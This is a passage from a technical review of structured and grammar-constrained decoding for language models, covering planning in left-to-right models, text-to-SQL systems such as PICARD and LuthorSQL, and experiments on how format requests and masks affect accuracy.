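| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0 / 2.0 | 45.0 / 41.7 |

The schema made little difference to accuracy. It reduced unsafe acceptance for the two smallest models by more than chance would explain, but Gemma still accepted orders unsafely in over 40% of cases. The paper recommends a separate program that checks business rules before any order goes through. Conditioning on the schema would not replace that program, because it still allows wrong orders that fit the schema.

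A developer can also write such rules in the text description that a schema may attach to each field. The model reads these rules, but the mask doesn't enforce them, so the output may still break them. Lin found that when a description contradicted the system prompt, accuracy fell by 5 to 45 points, and even GPT-5.5 dropped from 100% to 73%. A good description may therefore help, but an outdated one can lower accuracy.

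### Do left-to-right models plan ahead?

The order of the fields would matter less if a model could work out the invoice total before it began the record. A model that writes from left to right may still prepare a word well before writing it, because the network computes many internal values at every position and later positions can use them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers changed these features, the model ended the second line with a different word and changed the words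 leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a two-part test for planning. An internal representation must cause a particular word to appear later (forward planning) and shape the text before that word so that the word fits (backward planning). They applied the test to the open Qwen-3 models. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the word after it, "accountant". The models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when that was correct, but did so less often when the researchers switched off the features for the planned word.

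The same models planned much less in verse. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme. Changing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line made it use a different rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it then wrote before the rhyme led into the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The model had planned the rhyme but not the words leading up to it, except for a few short phrases such as "in the night".

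The evidence from other open models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 of them, with as few as 1 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme from the internal values at the line break in three model families, and the signal grew with model size. But when they replaced those values, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on them. So a model's internal values may contain information about a later word that the model doesn't use there. Planning seems to increase with size, so today's leading models may well plan further ahead than any of the models in these studies.

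Planning can help or hurt masked output. A model that computes the total in advance can fill in the invoice correctly, but a model may plan for text that the mask will forbid. Suppose a grammar allows "a" or "an" followed by either "bookkeeper" or "teacher". A model preparing to write "accountant" chooses "an", the mask then blocks "accountant", and the output reads "an bookkeeper". The mask acts on the probabilities after the network has computed them, so the model can take the grammar into account only if the prompt describes it or the text so far reveals it.

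Lin, Jaech and colleagues point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that a standard language model does only a limited amount of computation for each next-token probability (polynomial in the length of the text). No amount of training lets it represent distributions whose next-token probabilities take more computation than that. One alternative they consider is a model with hidden variables, which don't appear in the final text. Written reasoning plays a similar role when the software discards it before passing on the record.

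*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) applies this kind of argument to constraints. It proves that, if P ≠ NP, there are a fast next-token model and a fast test for finished outputs for which no fast left-to-right model can produce all of the first model's passing outputs and nothing else. For some constraints, then, even a model trained for the purpose could not match exact conditioning. The proof uses specially constructed cases and doesn't show that this limit applies to invoices.

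In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found that a model can fail at a task that is easy to solve. Several unbranched paths lead outward from a central point, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to know which path leads to that endpoint. After that, each point follows from the one before.

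Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 such examples. On new examples, the models picked a path no better than chance, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When they trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, even small models learned the task. They argue that the forward order fails because the model always sees the correct earlier points during training. It quickly learns to copy the next connection from the map, which leaves too little information to learn the first step. When they supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. In later work from Apple, *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues improved results on mazes and Sudoku by training models to compute several steps ahead before choosing certain tokens, so part of the weakness comes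 from how models are trained.

A grammar that only required real connections would accept all these wrong paths. If it also required the path to end at the goal, a wrong first step would no longer be a valid prefix, and the mask would remove it. The checker can therefore block early mistakes that the model would otherwise make, but only if the developer can write the goal as a rule and the checker can test prefixes against it.

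*CTGBench*, a Stanford course project by Weng, Weng and Cheng, tested how well models follow rules about later text with only a prompt and no mask. Some rules applied word by word, such as starting every word with the same letter, and others applied to the whole text, such as using exactly 20 words. Averaged over five models, 60.2% of outputs passed the word-by-word rules, 23.7% passed the whole-text rules, and 14.7% passed when a prompt combined the two. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 45.2% on whole-text rules, and newer models may do better. The failed texts were mostly fluent and on topic, averaging 2.42 out of 3 for coherence.

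A mask could enforce many of these rules without making the model any better at planning for them. In one prompt, the last letters of five tips must spell FRUIT. A mask that requires the third tip to end in "u" would rule out very few tokens at first, because almost any beginning can be extended to a sentence that ends in "u". The model would write an ordinary tip, but the mask would prevent it from stopping there, so it would keep adding words until one happened to end in "u" or the token budget ran out.

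## What goes wrong when the output is a database query?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. It is useful for studying output that is valid but wrong, because SQL has a strict grammar and a program can run each query and check the result.

A relational database keeps its data in tables, with a column for each kind of fact and a row for each thing recorded. Eyal, Bachar and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval*, use a museum as an example. A simplified version, with invented rows, has one table for visitors and one for visits:

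```
visitor                   visit
id   name   level         visitor_id   spent
1    Ana    1             1            20
2    Ben    2             1            15
3    Cleo   1             2            40
                          3            10
```

Suppose someone asks how much the visitors with membership level 1 spent in total. The amounts are in one table and the levels in the other, so the query needs a join, which pairs rows from two tables that share a value:

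```
SELECT SUM(visit.spent)
FROM visitor JOIN visit ON visitor.id = visit.visitor_id
WHERE visitor.level = 1
```

The join produces four rows, one per visit, each with the visitor's details attached. The `WHERE` line keeps the three rows with level 1, and `SUM` adds 20, 15 and 10 to get 45.

The sum is the last step in this calculation, but SQL puts it near the start of the query. A model that writes SQL from left to right has to choose the output column, and whether to add, count or list its values, before it has written which tables the query uses and how they are joined. The model that had to write the invoice's total before its items had the same problem.

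### A query that runs and returns the wrong number

Now suppose the question is how many level-1 visitors have come to the museum. The answer is two, Ana and Cleo. A model might write:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM visitor JOIN visit ON visitor.id = visit.visitor_id
WHERE visitor.level = 1
```

This query parses, names only real columns and returns 3. `COUNT(*)` counts rows, and the join produces one row per visit, so Ana is counted twice. The query should have started with `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT visitor.id)`. `COUNT(*)` would have been a sensible way to count people in the `visitor` table alone, but the join that the model wrote afterwards made it wrong.

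A mask can't prevent this, because both versions are valid SQL for this database and the grammar contains nothing about the question. Better sampling would help only if the model gave the complete correct query a higher probability than the complete wrong one.

The usual measure of success is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a reference query. This measure can count a wrong query as correct. If Ana had come only once, for example, the wrong query would also have returned 2. A stricter version compares the two queries' results on several variants of the database. Exact match instead compares the parts of the two queries, so it can reject a correct query that is written differently from the reference.

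Three benchmarks recur in this research. WikiSQL has 80,654 questions, each about a single table. Spider has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. Many of its questions need joins, and it tests models on databases they did not see in training. BIRD uses large real databases with untidy values and supplies an expert's hint with each question.

### PICARD

Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, built a checker that knows the database's tables and columns as well as SQL's grammar. It has three levels of strictness, and each includes the checks of the level before it:

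| Level | What it checks | A mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Lexing | Spelling of keywords, and whether table and column names exist | `cell_phone`, where the column is `cell_number` |
| Parsing | Order of the clauses, and whether a named table has the named column | `visit.level`, where `level` belongs to `visitor` |
| Parsing with guards | Whether the `FROM` clause supplies every column the query uses | `select maker, model from car_makers`, where no single table but `model_list` has both columns |

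The car query shows the problem with SQL putting columns before tables. The model named two correct columns and then picked a table that lacked one of them. PICARD can't reject `car_makers` immediately, because the query might still join another table that has the missing column. It therefore checks whether the tables contain the columns only once the `FROM` clause is complete, and greedy decoding cannot then go back and choose a different table.

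Scholak and colleagues therefore combined PICARD with beam search, so that if one partial query failed, others remained. The checker helped only modestly with greedy decoding. Most of the improvement came from keeping two partial queries instead of one, and keeping more than four added little. Without the checker, beam search did not help these models. Checking only finished queries worked much less well than checking at every step, although the difference shrank as the beam grew.

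The models were from T5, an older family of open language models, and were trained further on Spider. With four partial queries, PICARD raised execution accuracy on the development questions from 57.9% to 68.4% for the smallest model and from 71.4% to 76.3% for the largest, which has 3 billion parameters. When the largest model's input also included values from the database, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 79.3%. The average time per question rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds.

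Without PICARD, 12% of the largest model's queries failed to run. PICARD reduced this to 2% of questions, for which the search ran out of valid candidates and produced no usable query. Accuracy rose by only about 5 points while the failure rate fell by 10, so roughly half of the repaired queries must have been wrong. The share of queries that ran but returned a wrong result grew by about 5 points, to around a fifth of all questions. Users therefore get more correct answers, but also more wrong ones, which, unlike failed queries, produce no error message.

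Scholak and colleagues do not sort the remaining errors by cause. They suggest further checks, such as allowing comparisons only between values of the same type, but such checks would not catch the visitor miscount.

### Running the query before it is finished

Running a query can reveal mistakes that a grammar cannot catch. In *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding* (2018), Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues ran partial queries during generation and discarded any that caused an error or returned nothing.

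One WikiSQL question asks how long Joyce Jacobs portrayed her character. The model generated a condition that searched for her name in the `character` column, which is valid SQL but matches no row. The decoder dropped that condition and used one that matched her name in the `actor` column.

For the best model on WikiSQL, this method cut execution errors from 10.7% to 0.01% and raised accuracy from 78.4% to 83.8%. As with PICARD, only about half of the repaired queries were right. On ATIS, a set of flight questions whose queries refer to six tables on average, errors fell from 10.5% to 6.3% and accuracy rose only from 77.0% to 77.9%. Wang and colleagues could check only finished queries on ATIS, which is probably part of why the gains were smaller.

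The rule against empty results can also reject correct queries. If nobody with level 3 has visited the museum, the correct query for a list of such visitors returns nothing, and the decoder discards it. Lukovnikov, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Translating Natural Language to SQL using Pointer-Generator Networks*, point out that much of the method's gain depends on assuming that every question has a non-empty answer. The rule would also still accept the query that miscounts the visitors, because its result, 3, is not empty.

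### Does the order of writing matter?

Lukovnikov and colleagues also tested whether order affects accuracy by training models on WikiSQL queries with the `WHERE` conditions in different orders. The order of these conditions doesn't change a query's meaning. Accuracy was 72.1% with the original order, 72.1% with the order reversed and 69.6% with a random order. Using a consistent order seems to matter more than which order is used.

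The experiment moved only conditions on a single table, so it can't show whether writing `SELECT` before the joins does harm. The error counts are only suggestive. Where the `SELECT` clause was wrong, the model had chosen the wrong aggregation (a count instead of a plain list, for example) in 69% of cases and the wrong column in 37%. WikiSQL has no joins, so aggregations are evidently hard for models even when no later join can affect them.

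*T5QL* (Arcadinho, Aparício and colleagues, 2022) uses a grammar that puts `FROM` before `SELECT`, so once the model has written `from visitor select`, the mask allows only that table's columns. Using the smallest of PICARD's three models, T5QL matched 69.3% of Spider's reference queries exactly, compared with 66.6% for PICARD. But T5QL also uses a second model to rank the finished queries, and this ranking alone added 1.7 points in a run with eight partial queries, so it is unclear how much the clause order helped.

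### Writing a plan instead of SQL

Eyal and colleagues replaced SQL with an intermediate language, Query Plan Language (QPL), in which a query builds up from the tables. For the museum's total, a plan in simplified notation looks like this:

```
1. Scan visitor, keep level = 1, output id
2. Scan visit, output visitor_id and spent
3. Join 1 and 2 where id = visitor_id, output spent
4. Aggregate 3, output SUM(spent)
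```

A model that writes this plan writes the join before the sum, so by the time it reaches the sum, the plan already shows that each row stands for a visit. Each step also runs by itself, so a user can inspect the intermediate results. QPL has nine operations, which can feed into one another freely, and a program translates the finished plan into SQL. Eyal and colleagues created training examples by converting the plans that Microsoft's database software makes before it runs a query. This worked for over 99% of Spider's queries.

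They then trained a model with 770 million parameters to write QPL and adapted PICARD's method to the new grammar. For comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo, a much larger model without special training, wrote SQL in similar small steps. Depth is the number of levels of operations above the table scans, so the museum plan has a depth of 2.

| Depth of the correct plan | Development questions | QPL, trained model | Stepwise SQL, GPT-3.5-turbo |
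|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | 87.1% | 77.7% |
| 1 | 397 | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| 2 | 214 | 65.9% | 60.3% |
| 3 | 143 | 72.4% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 30 | 63.2% | 30.0% |

Eyal and colleagues conclude that QPL does better on complex queries. Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because only one of the two models was trained to write its query language. The overall QPL score of 73.6% also excludes plans that did not become working SQL, and counting those as failures lowers it to 63.4%. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.3% when it wrote ordinary SQL. On the questions that Spider itself labels "hard", QPL scored 36.9% and ordinary SQL 72.5%. Some of QPL's failures came from the translation program rather than the model, so a better translator would narrow the gap, but the experiment does not show that writing the plan first makes a model more accurate.

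A model can also sketch its plan in ordinary language before writing any SQL, which needs no new query language.

### Reusing the structure of old queries

Many organisations ask the same kinds of questions repeatedly. In one large bank's query log, more than half of the questions would have matched an earlier one whose query differed only in constants such as names, dates and amounts. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi, 2025) describes TeCoD, a system that uses this repetition by storing past queries as templates with the constants removed. The template for the museum's first query would end in `WHERE visitor.level = [number]`, with everything before `[number]` fixed.

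When a new question arrives, a matching model looks for a template that fits. If it finds one, the mask forces the language model to follow the template, leaving it only the constants to choose. If it finds none, the language model writes the query freely. The results below are execution accuracies on BIRD questions that had a matching template:

| Model | Question only | Three similar examples in the prompt | Template in the prompt | Template enforced by the mask |
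|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% | 73.9% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 62.5% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| XiYanSQL-14B | 55.7% | 79.9% | 90.4% | 88.1% |

The test favoured enforcement, because each question's template came from a close variant that another model had written. On 73 questions that recurred naturally in BIRD, Llama's accuracy rose less, from 83.6% with three examples to 89.0% with enforcement.

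Choosing the wrong template normally rules out the correct query. TeCoD chose the right template for 92% of the BIRD questions that had one, and correctly rejected every template for 89% of the questions that had none. On questions without a template, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. The strongest model in the table did slightly better when the template was only a suggestion, perhaps because it could ignore a template that did not fit.

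Most of the remaining errors were wrong constants. One query needed account number 3 and an amount of 3539, but the model wrote 3539 for both. In another, the model ended a French title with two quotation marks instead of one. SQL uses two quotation marks to represent one inside a string, so under the grammar the string was still open. The mask therefore allowed the model to continue the string with the rest of the query and more SQL after that, and every token was valid.

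Splitting a template into fixed text and gaps also brings back the problem of tokens that cross boundaries. When TeCoD did not let the model's tokens overlap the edges of a gap, Llama's accuracy in a test on BIRD fell from 92% to 79%.

### Filling every slot at once

TeCoD needs an old query with the right structure, whereas *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) lets the model assemble a new structure from a fixed set of slots. Together the slots form a plan for the query, with up to four output columns, up to four filters, the grouping, the sort order and so on. A 7-billion-parameter language model reads the question and the database's schema (its list of tables and columns) and scores the options for all the slots in a single pass. Because the model doesn't write the query from left to right, it doesn't have to choose one part of the plan before the others.

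Filter values must come from the question, its hint or the database, which stops the model from inventing them. An ordinary program, the compiler, then turns the plan into SQL and adds the joins. It looks for the most direct way to connect all the tables in the plan through foreign keys, which are columns such as `visit.visitor_id` that refer to rows in another table. The model can suggest a route but does not write the joins. The joins can still be wrong if the question requires a less direct connection.

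The score of a plan is the sum of the log probabilities of its choices. This makes it easy to list the best plans without running the model again, but the choices may not fit together. Suppose someone asks how many level-1 visitors the museum has had, and the model is unsure whether this means everyone on the list or only those who came. In the invented example below, it considers three queries possible:

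| What to count | Join `visit`? | Probability as a whole query | Product of the two slot scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | No | 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Different ids | Yes | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Different names | Yes | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| All rows | Yes | 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

The most probable choice is "all rows" in the first slot and "yes" in the second. Together they produce the query that counts Ana twice, which no one looking at the whole query would choose. LuthorSQL scores some choices based on others, such as an aggregation based on its column, but it doesn't score the plan as a whole.

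The system therefore compiles and runs up to 32 plans. A validator, which is a second set of trained weights on the same base model, judges each complete SQL query against the question. LuthorSQL returns the query with the highest validator score among those that produce a result. Memon and colleagues trained the validator on almost correct queries, including some with `COUNT` in place of `COUNT DISTINCT`, after finding that an earlier version often accepted queries that counted the wrong thing. On 796 questions from eight databases, the top plan alone was right 49.12% of the time, while the query chosen using the validator was right 59.05% of the time.

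Separate models that check queries also help systems that write SQL in other ways. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*, trained a model to spot wrong queries among those that run. One system's own probabilities identified 36% of its wrong queries and wrongly flagged 7% of its correct ones, while the separate model identified 68% and wrongly flagged 13%. For two other systems, the share of wrong queries identified rose from 19% to 44% and from 15% to 37%, so most still went undetected.

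### What a narrow grammar gains and loses

LuthorSQL scored 68.03% on BIRD's hidden test of 1,789 questions, typically taking 0.84 seconds per question on one graphics processor. It scored 59.39% on the 1,534 public development questions, and Memon and colleagues cannot explain the difference. Its grammar can express 84.6% of the development queries. The grammar does not cover calculations over a sliding range of rows, formulas unlike those in its training data, or some nested queries.

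On the 796 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.26% as an agent that could inspect the database and try up to eight queries before answering. LuthorSQL's published figures allow a rough account of where its 59.05% falls short:

| Outcome for LuthorSQL | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 470 |
| Grammar could not express the reference query (counted as wrong) | 126 |
| Grammar could express it, but no correct plan among the candidates | 130 |
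| Correct plan among the candidates, but the validator chose another | 70 |

The narrow grammar accounts for 126 of the 326 failures. A perfect model restricted to the same grammar would have scored 84.2%, well above the agent's score, so most of the failures come from choosing badly among plans that the grammar allows. Memon and colleagues tried a larger grammar, but it did not improve accuracy.

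There is also no evidence that the slots make a model of this size more accurate. OmniSQL-7B, the model LuthorSQL is built on, scored 62.6% on the development questions when it wrote SQL token by token. An earlier version of LuthorSQL did about as well as OmniSQL on questions within the grammar, but on the rest it scored 14.8% to OmniSQL's 35.9%. The slots do provide speed, freedom from syntax errors and a list of alternatives that takes little computation to produce. The plans can also be translated automatically for other database systems, and accuracy on five of them was within 3.1 points of the original.

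The comparison with Opus needs some care because the agent may have seen the benchmarks in training. Given only a question and the database's name, it reproduced 48% to 92% of the reference queries word for word, depending on the benchmark. But its accuracy did not fall when Memon and colleagues renamed every table and column in one set of databases and reworded the questions, so memorization probably explains little of its lead.

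Memon and colleagues combine the two systems so that the agent can handle questions that the grammar can't. The combined system uses LuthorSQL's answer if the validator scores one result well above the next best, and otherwise sends the question to the agent. On 227 new questions about databases published after the agent's training, this cut the cost of calling Opus by a third, with an accuracy of 95.2% compared with 95.6% for the agent alone. On BIRD's development questions, the same threshold gave an accuracy about 3 points lower than always calling the agent. The agent was much more accurate than LuthorSQL there, even on questions where the validator was confident.

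## Is accuracy lost to the mask or to the request for a format?

A developer who needs JSON usually does two things: describes the format in the prompt and switches on a mask. Either could make the answers worse. The prompt changes what the model sets out to write, and the mask changes which of its tokens survive. A comparison between free text and masked JSON measures both effects together. Separating them takes a third condition, in which the prompt asks for JSON and no mask applies. If acc stands for the share of correct answers, then

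$$\text{acc}_{\text{free}} - \text{acc}_{\text{masked}} = \underbrace{(\text{acc}_{\text{free}} - \text{acc}_{\text{asked}})}_{\text{cost of the request}} + \underbrace{(\text{acc}_{\text{asked}} - \text{acc}_{\text{masked}})}_{\text{cost of the mask}}.$$

A negative loss means that accuracy improved. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much accuracy is lost to the mask and how much to the request for a format, partly because few experiments changed only one thing at a time.

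### The losses reported in 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five models on reasoning tasks, including GSM8K's school-level math problems and Last Letter, a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names (Anna, Tom, Eva and Paul give "amal"). The models answered in free text, in JSON requested by the prompt, or in the provider's JSON mode, which ensures that the output parses but doesn't enforce a schema. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three models with JSON-mode results.

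| Model | GSM8K: free text / JSON requested / JSON mode | Last Letter: free text / JSON requested / JSON mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 / 49.3 / 29.9 | 56.7 / 25.2 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 / 89.2 / 47.8 | 65.4 / 77.0 / 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7 / 48.9 / 65.4 | 70.1 / 28.0 / 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally do more harm to reasoning. But they also found that every GPT-3.5 reply to the Last Letter task in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field. JSON mode allowed this because valid JSON can have its fields in any order, and the model therefore had to give the letters before it had worked through the names. The fall to 1.8% was therefore mainly due to field order.

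Some of the losses without JSON mode came from replies that did not parse. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON with particular fields, and 60% of those replies did not parse. A mask would have prevented that kind of failure. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, Claude scored 87.0%.

Stricter formats instead raised accuracy on classification tasks, which need little reasoning. On a set of medical cases with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% when asked for JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode.

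Tam and colleagues later added results for GPT-4o-mini with full schema enforcement. On GSM8K, the model scored 94.6% in free text, 87.2% when the prompt asked for a format and 91.7% with the schema enforced. Enforcing the schema gave higher scores than the prompt alone on all three reasoning tasks, which is evidence against the idea that stricter constraints reduce accuracy more.

### The reply from the makers of Outlines

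In *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal published by .txt, the company behind Outlines, Kurt objects that the prompts did not match. The free-text prompt for Last Letter specified the form of the reply. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama told the model to use "the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields.

Kurt reran three tasks with Llama-3-8B. His JSON prompt for Last Letter named the fields and showed a worked example in the required format. Structured generation scored higher on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects.

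These gains are small. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so four points are about six questions. His schema also required the answer to be exactly four capital letters, which gave the decoder information about the answer as well as its format. The prompt mattered more than the mask, since moving from the free-text prompt to the JSON prompt raised masked accuracy from 68% to 77%.

Kurt's most useful finding is that measured accuracy can depend heavily on how answers are extracted from the replies. Tam and colleagues had used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to pick out each final answer. Kurt scored one file of their saved Last Letter replies in three ways. A strict search for "answer is" followed by four letters gave 35%, Claude gave 57%, and a more flexible set of search patterns gave 61%. An experiment that extracts answers more leniently from free text than from JSON, or the reverse,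 can therefore show a large format effect even when the format makes no difference to accuracy.

Neither side had settled the question. Tam and colleagues had changed both the prompt and the enforcement, and Kurt had tested only one small model, on behalf of a company whose business is structured generation.

### Switching the prompt and the mask separately

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran the experiment that earlier work lacked, using ten models, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) and three reasoning tests: competition math from MATH-500, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that described the format and gave examples, then with the same prompt and a mask. They left out the mask without the request because it produced incoherent text, so their figure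 for the mask's effect applies only when the prompt also describes the format.

Across the six open models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, the request cost 3.9 points on average and the mask another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also checked each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format for differences too large to be chance. They found 39:

| Where the difference appeared | Combinations |
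|---|---|
| With the request only | 24 |
| With the request, and again when the mask was added | 12 |
| Only when the mask was added | 3 |

So 36 of the 39 affected combinations were already affected before any mask applied.

Averaged over all the prompts, the mask raised the share of well-formed replies from 56% to 92%. The rest presumably ran out of tokens or hit faults in the engine. Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free text. Correct answers in malformed replies still earned credit, so the mask could not raise accuracy just by repairing the format.

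Here too, the scoring program at first missed correct answers, in this case MATH-500 answers that the formats had caused to be written differently from the reference, such as `10%` instead of 10. When Lee and colleagues replaced the program with a language model as judge, the average loss on MATH-500 fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

The small average for the mask hides a good deal of variation. Averaging the published results for JSON over the six open models gives these changes from free text, in points:

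| Test | JSON requested | JSON requested and masked |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −6.6 | −11.0 |
| GPQA | −6.9 | −7.3 |
| ZebraLogic | −1.8 | −3.4 |

On competition math, the mask added more than 4 points to the accuracy loss. For SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, it nearly doubled the loss, from 11.9 to 22.8 points. The 1.6 figure is therefore unreliable for small open models doing math in JSON.

Asking for a format may lower accuracy because the model seems to write down less of its working. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the same model's free-text reply to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most, and this pattern was almost the same with and without the mask. The evidence is only a correlation, since replies to hard questions may both vary more in length and contain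 more errors.

The request also affected writing. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for LaTeX, a judge model rated its writing 13.7 points lower. With the markup removed, leaving only the prose, the rating was still 10.1 points lower.

### Newer closed models, and one collapse

Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. Masks for JSON did not lower the accuracy of the three newer models either.

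Masks for the other formats did lower GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy. The model solved 88.9% of the math problems in free text. Asking for XML lowered that by only 2.7 points, but enforcing the XML grammar lowered it by 59.4 points, to 29.5%. The replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and the answer field often held a placeholder that a parser would accept, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

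The prompt was the same, so the mask must have caused this. GPT-5-nano, the previous version, scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output in JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars. If so, a model may resist the format tax only in the formats its maker trained it for.

Nobody outside the companies can tell where that resistance comes from. It could be special training, general ability or size. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results for open and closed models may differ partly because the closed ones are more capable.

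### Two passes and hidden reasoning

If the harm comes from reasoning and formatting in the same text, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the model answered in free text, with no mention of a format, and then rewrote its answer in a second call. This beat the single pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and did worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In the second, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before its formatted reply. Results improved by more than chance would explain in 43 comparisons and worsened in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

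With a scratchpad, most of the loss disappeared even though the prompt still asked for the format. A request for JSON therefore seems to do little damage when the model can reason outside the JSON. Draft-conditioned decoding and CRANE build a similar separation between reasoning and formatted output into the decoding procedure.

But the second pass seems to have done more than reformat. On GPQA, Olmo-3.1-32B scored about 8 points higher after the rewrite than in the original free text. Either the model corrected some of its mistakes or the rewrite made correct answers easier for the scoring program to find, so the average gain of 6.8 points probably overstates how much the separation itself recovered. On the writing tasks, the second pass recovered only part of the loss, and hidden reasoning didn't help.

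### Long instructions, long records and spare capacity

A prompt that asks for JSON is usually longer than one that asks for an answer, and the extra instructions alone might do the harm. *Capacity, Not Format* tests this with an unusual control, a prompt that asks for the same content as the JSON prompt but in ordinary prose. The JSON prompt has 1,774 characters and asks for the known values, an approach, checked steps and so on, while the short prompt has 82 characters. The results below are percentages on 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection. They concern only the request, because no grammar mask was active.

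| Model | Short prompt | Same content in prose | Same content in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The longer instructions lowered the two weaker models' scores by 8 or 9 points, and JSON lowered them by another 19 to 28. On GSM8K, which was easy for all of the models, JSON changed no score by more than 4 points. According to the paper, a model has limited capacity, and keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields leaves less of it for the problem.

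"Capacity" covers at least two things here. Haiku's JSON was so long that 49% of its replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%, so most of its 36-point loss came from truncation. GPT-4o-mini never reached the lower limit, and its score rose only from 34% to 36% with the higher one, so its loss is better evidence than Haiku's that formatting interferes with reasoning.

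The size of the schema also affected accuracy. GPT-4o solved 56.3% of the problems in free text, 58.7% with a schema that had one reasoning field and one answer field, and 42.3% with the full schema. With only an answer field, it solved 17.0%, because it had nowhere to write out its reasoning. A developer can lose accuracy by asking for too many fields or by leaving out the reasoning field.

The paper classifies 81 wrong replies written with the full schema, all to problems the same model had solved in free text. In 30 of them the model had skipped reasoning steps, and in 22 it had made arithmetic errors. Delaying the format recovered most of the loss. When the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to reason first and write the JSON at the end of the same reply, it scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4% when it did both at once and 59.6% in free text. Forcing the model to reply with a function call reduced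 its accuracy from 60% to 10%, since the call contained arguments and no reasoning.

The paper also argues that even the best closed models can lose accuracy when they answer in JSON. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from the AIME, a hard school math competition, in free text and 91.0% in JSON. The difference is seven problems, which could be chance (p = 0.09). With hidden reasoning switched on, the JSON score was 94.7%. A small loss is plausible on problems near the limit of a model's ability, but this result doesn't establish one.

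The experiment on schema size gives a further reason for caution. Sonnet originally scored 93% with the full schema but 60% and 63% in a later rerun, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. The paper attributes this to changes on the provider's servers, and researchers who test commercial models can't see when such changes happen. A shift of 30 points is as large as the effects the experiment set out to measure.

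### The same prompt, with and without the mask

Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking the final answer cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and malformed answers count as wrong. To test this, they ran eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve the tasks and one to rewrite answers. They compared masked and unmasked output under identical prompts in three arrangements: reasoning inside a JSON field, free reasoning followed by a JSON answer, and two passes. Masked output matched or beat unmasked output throughout.

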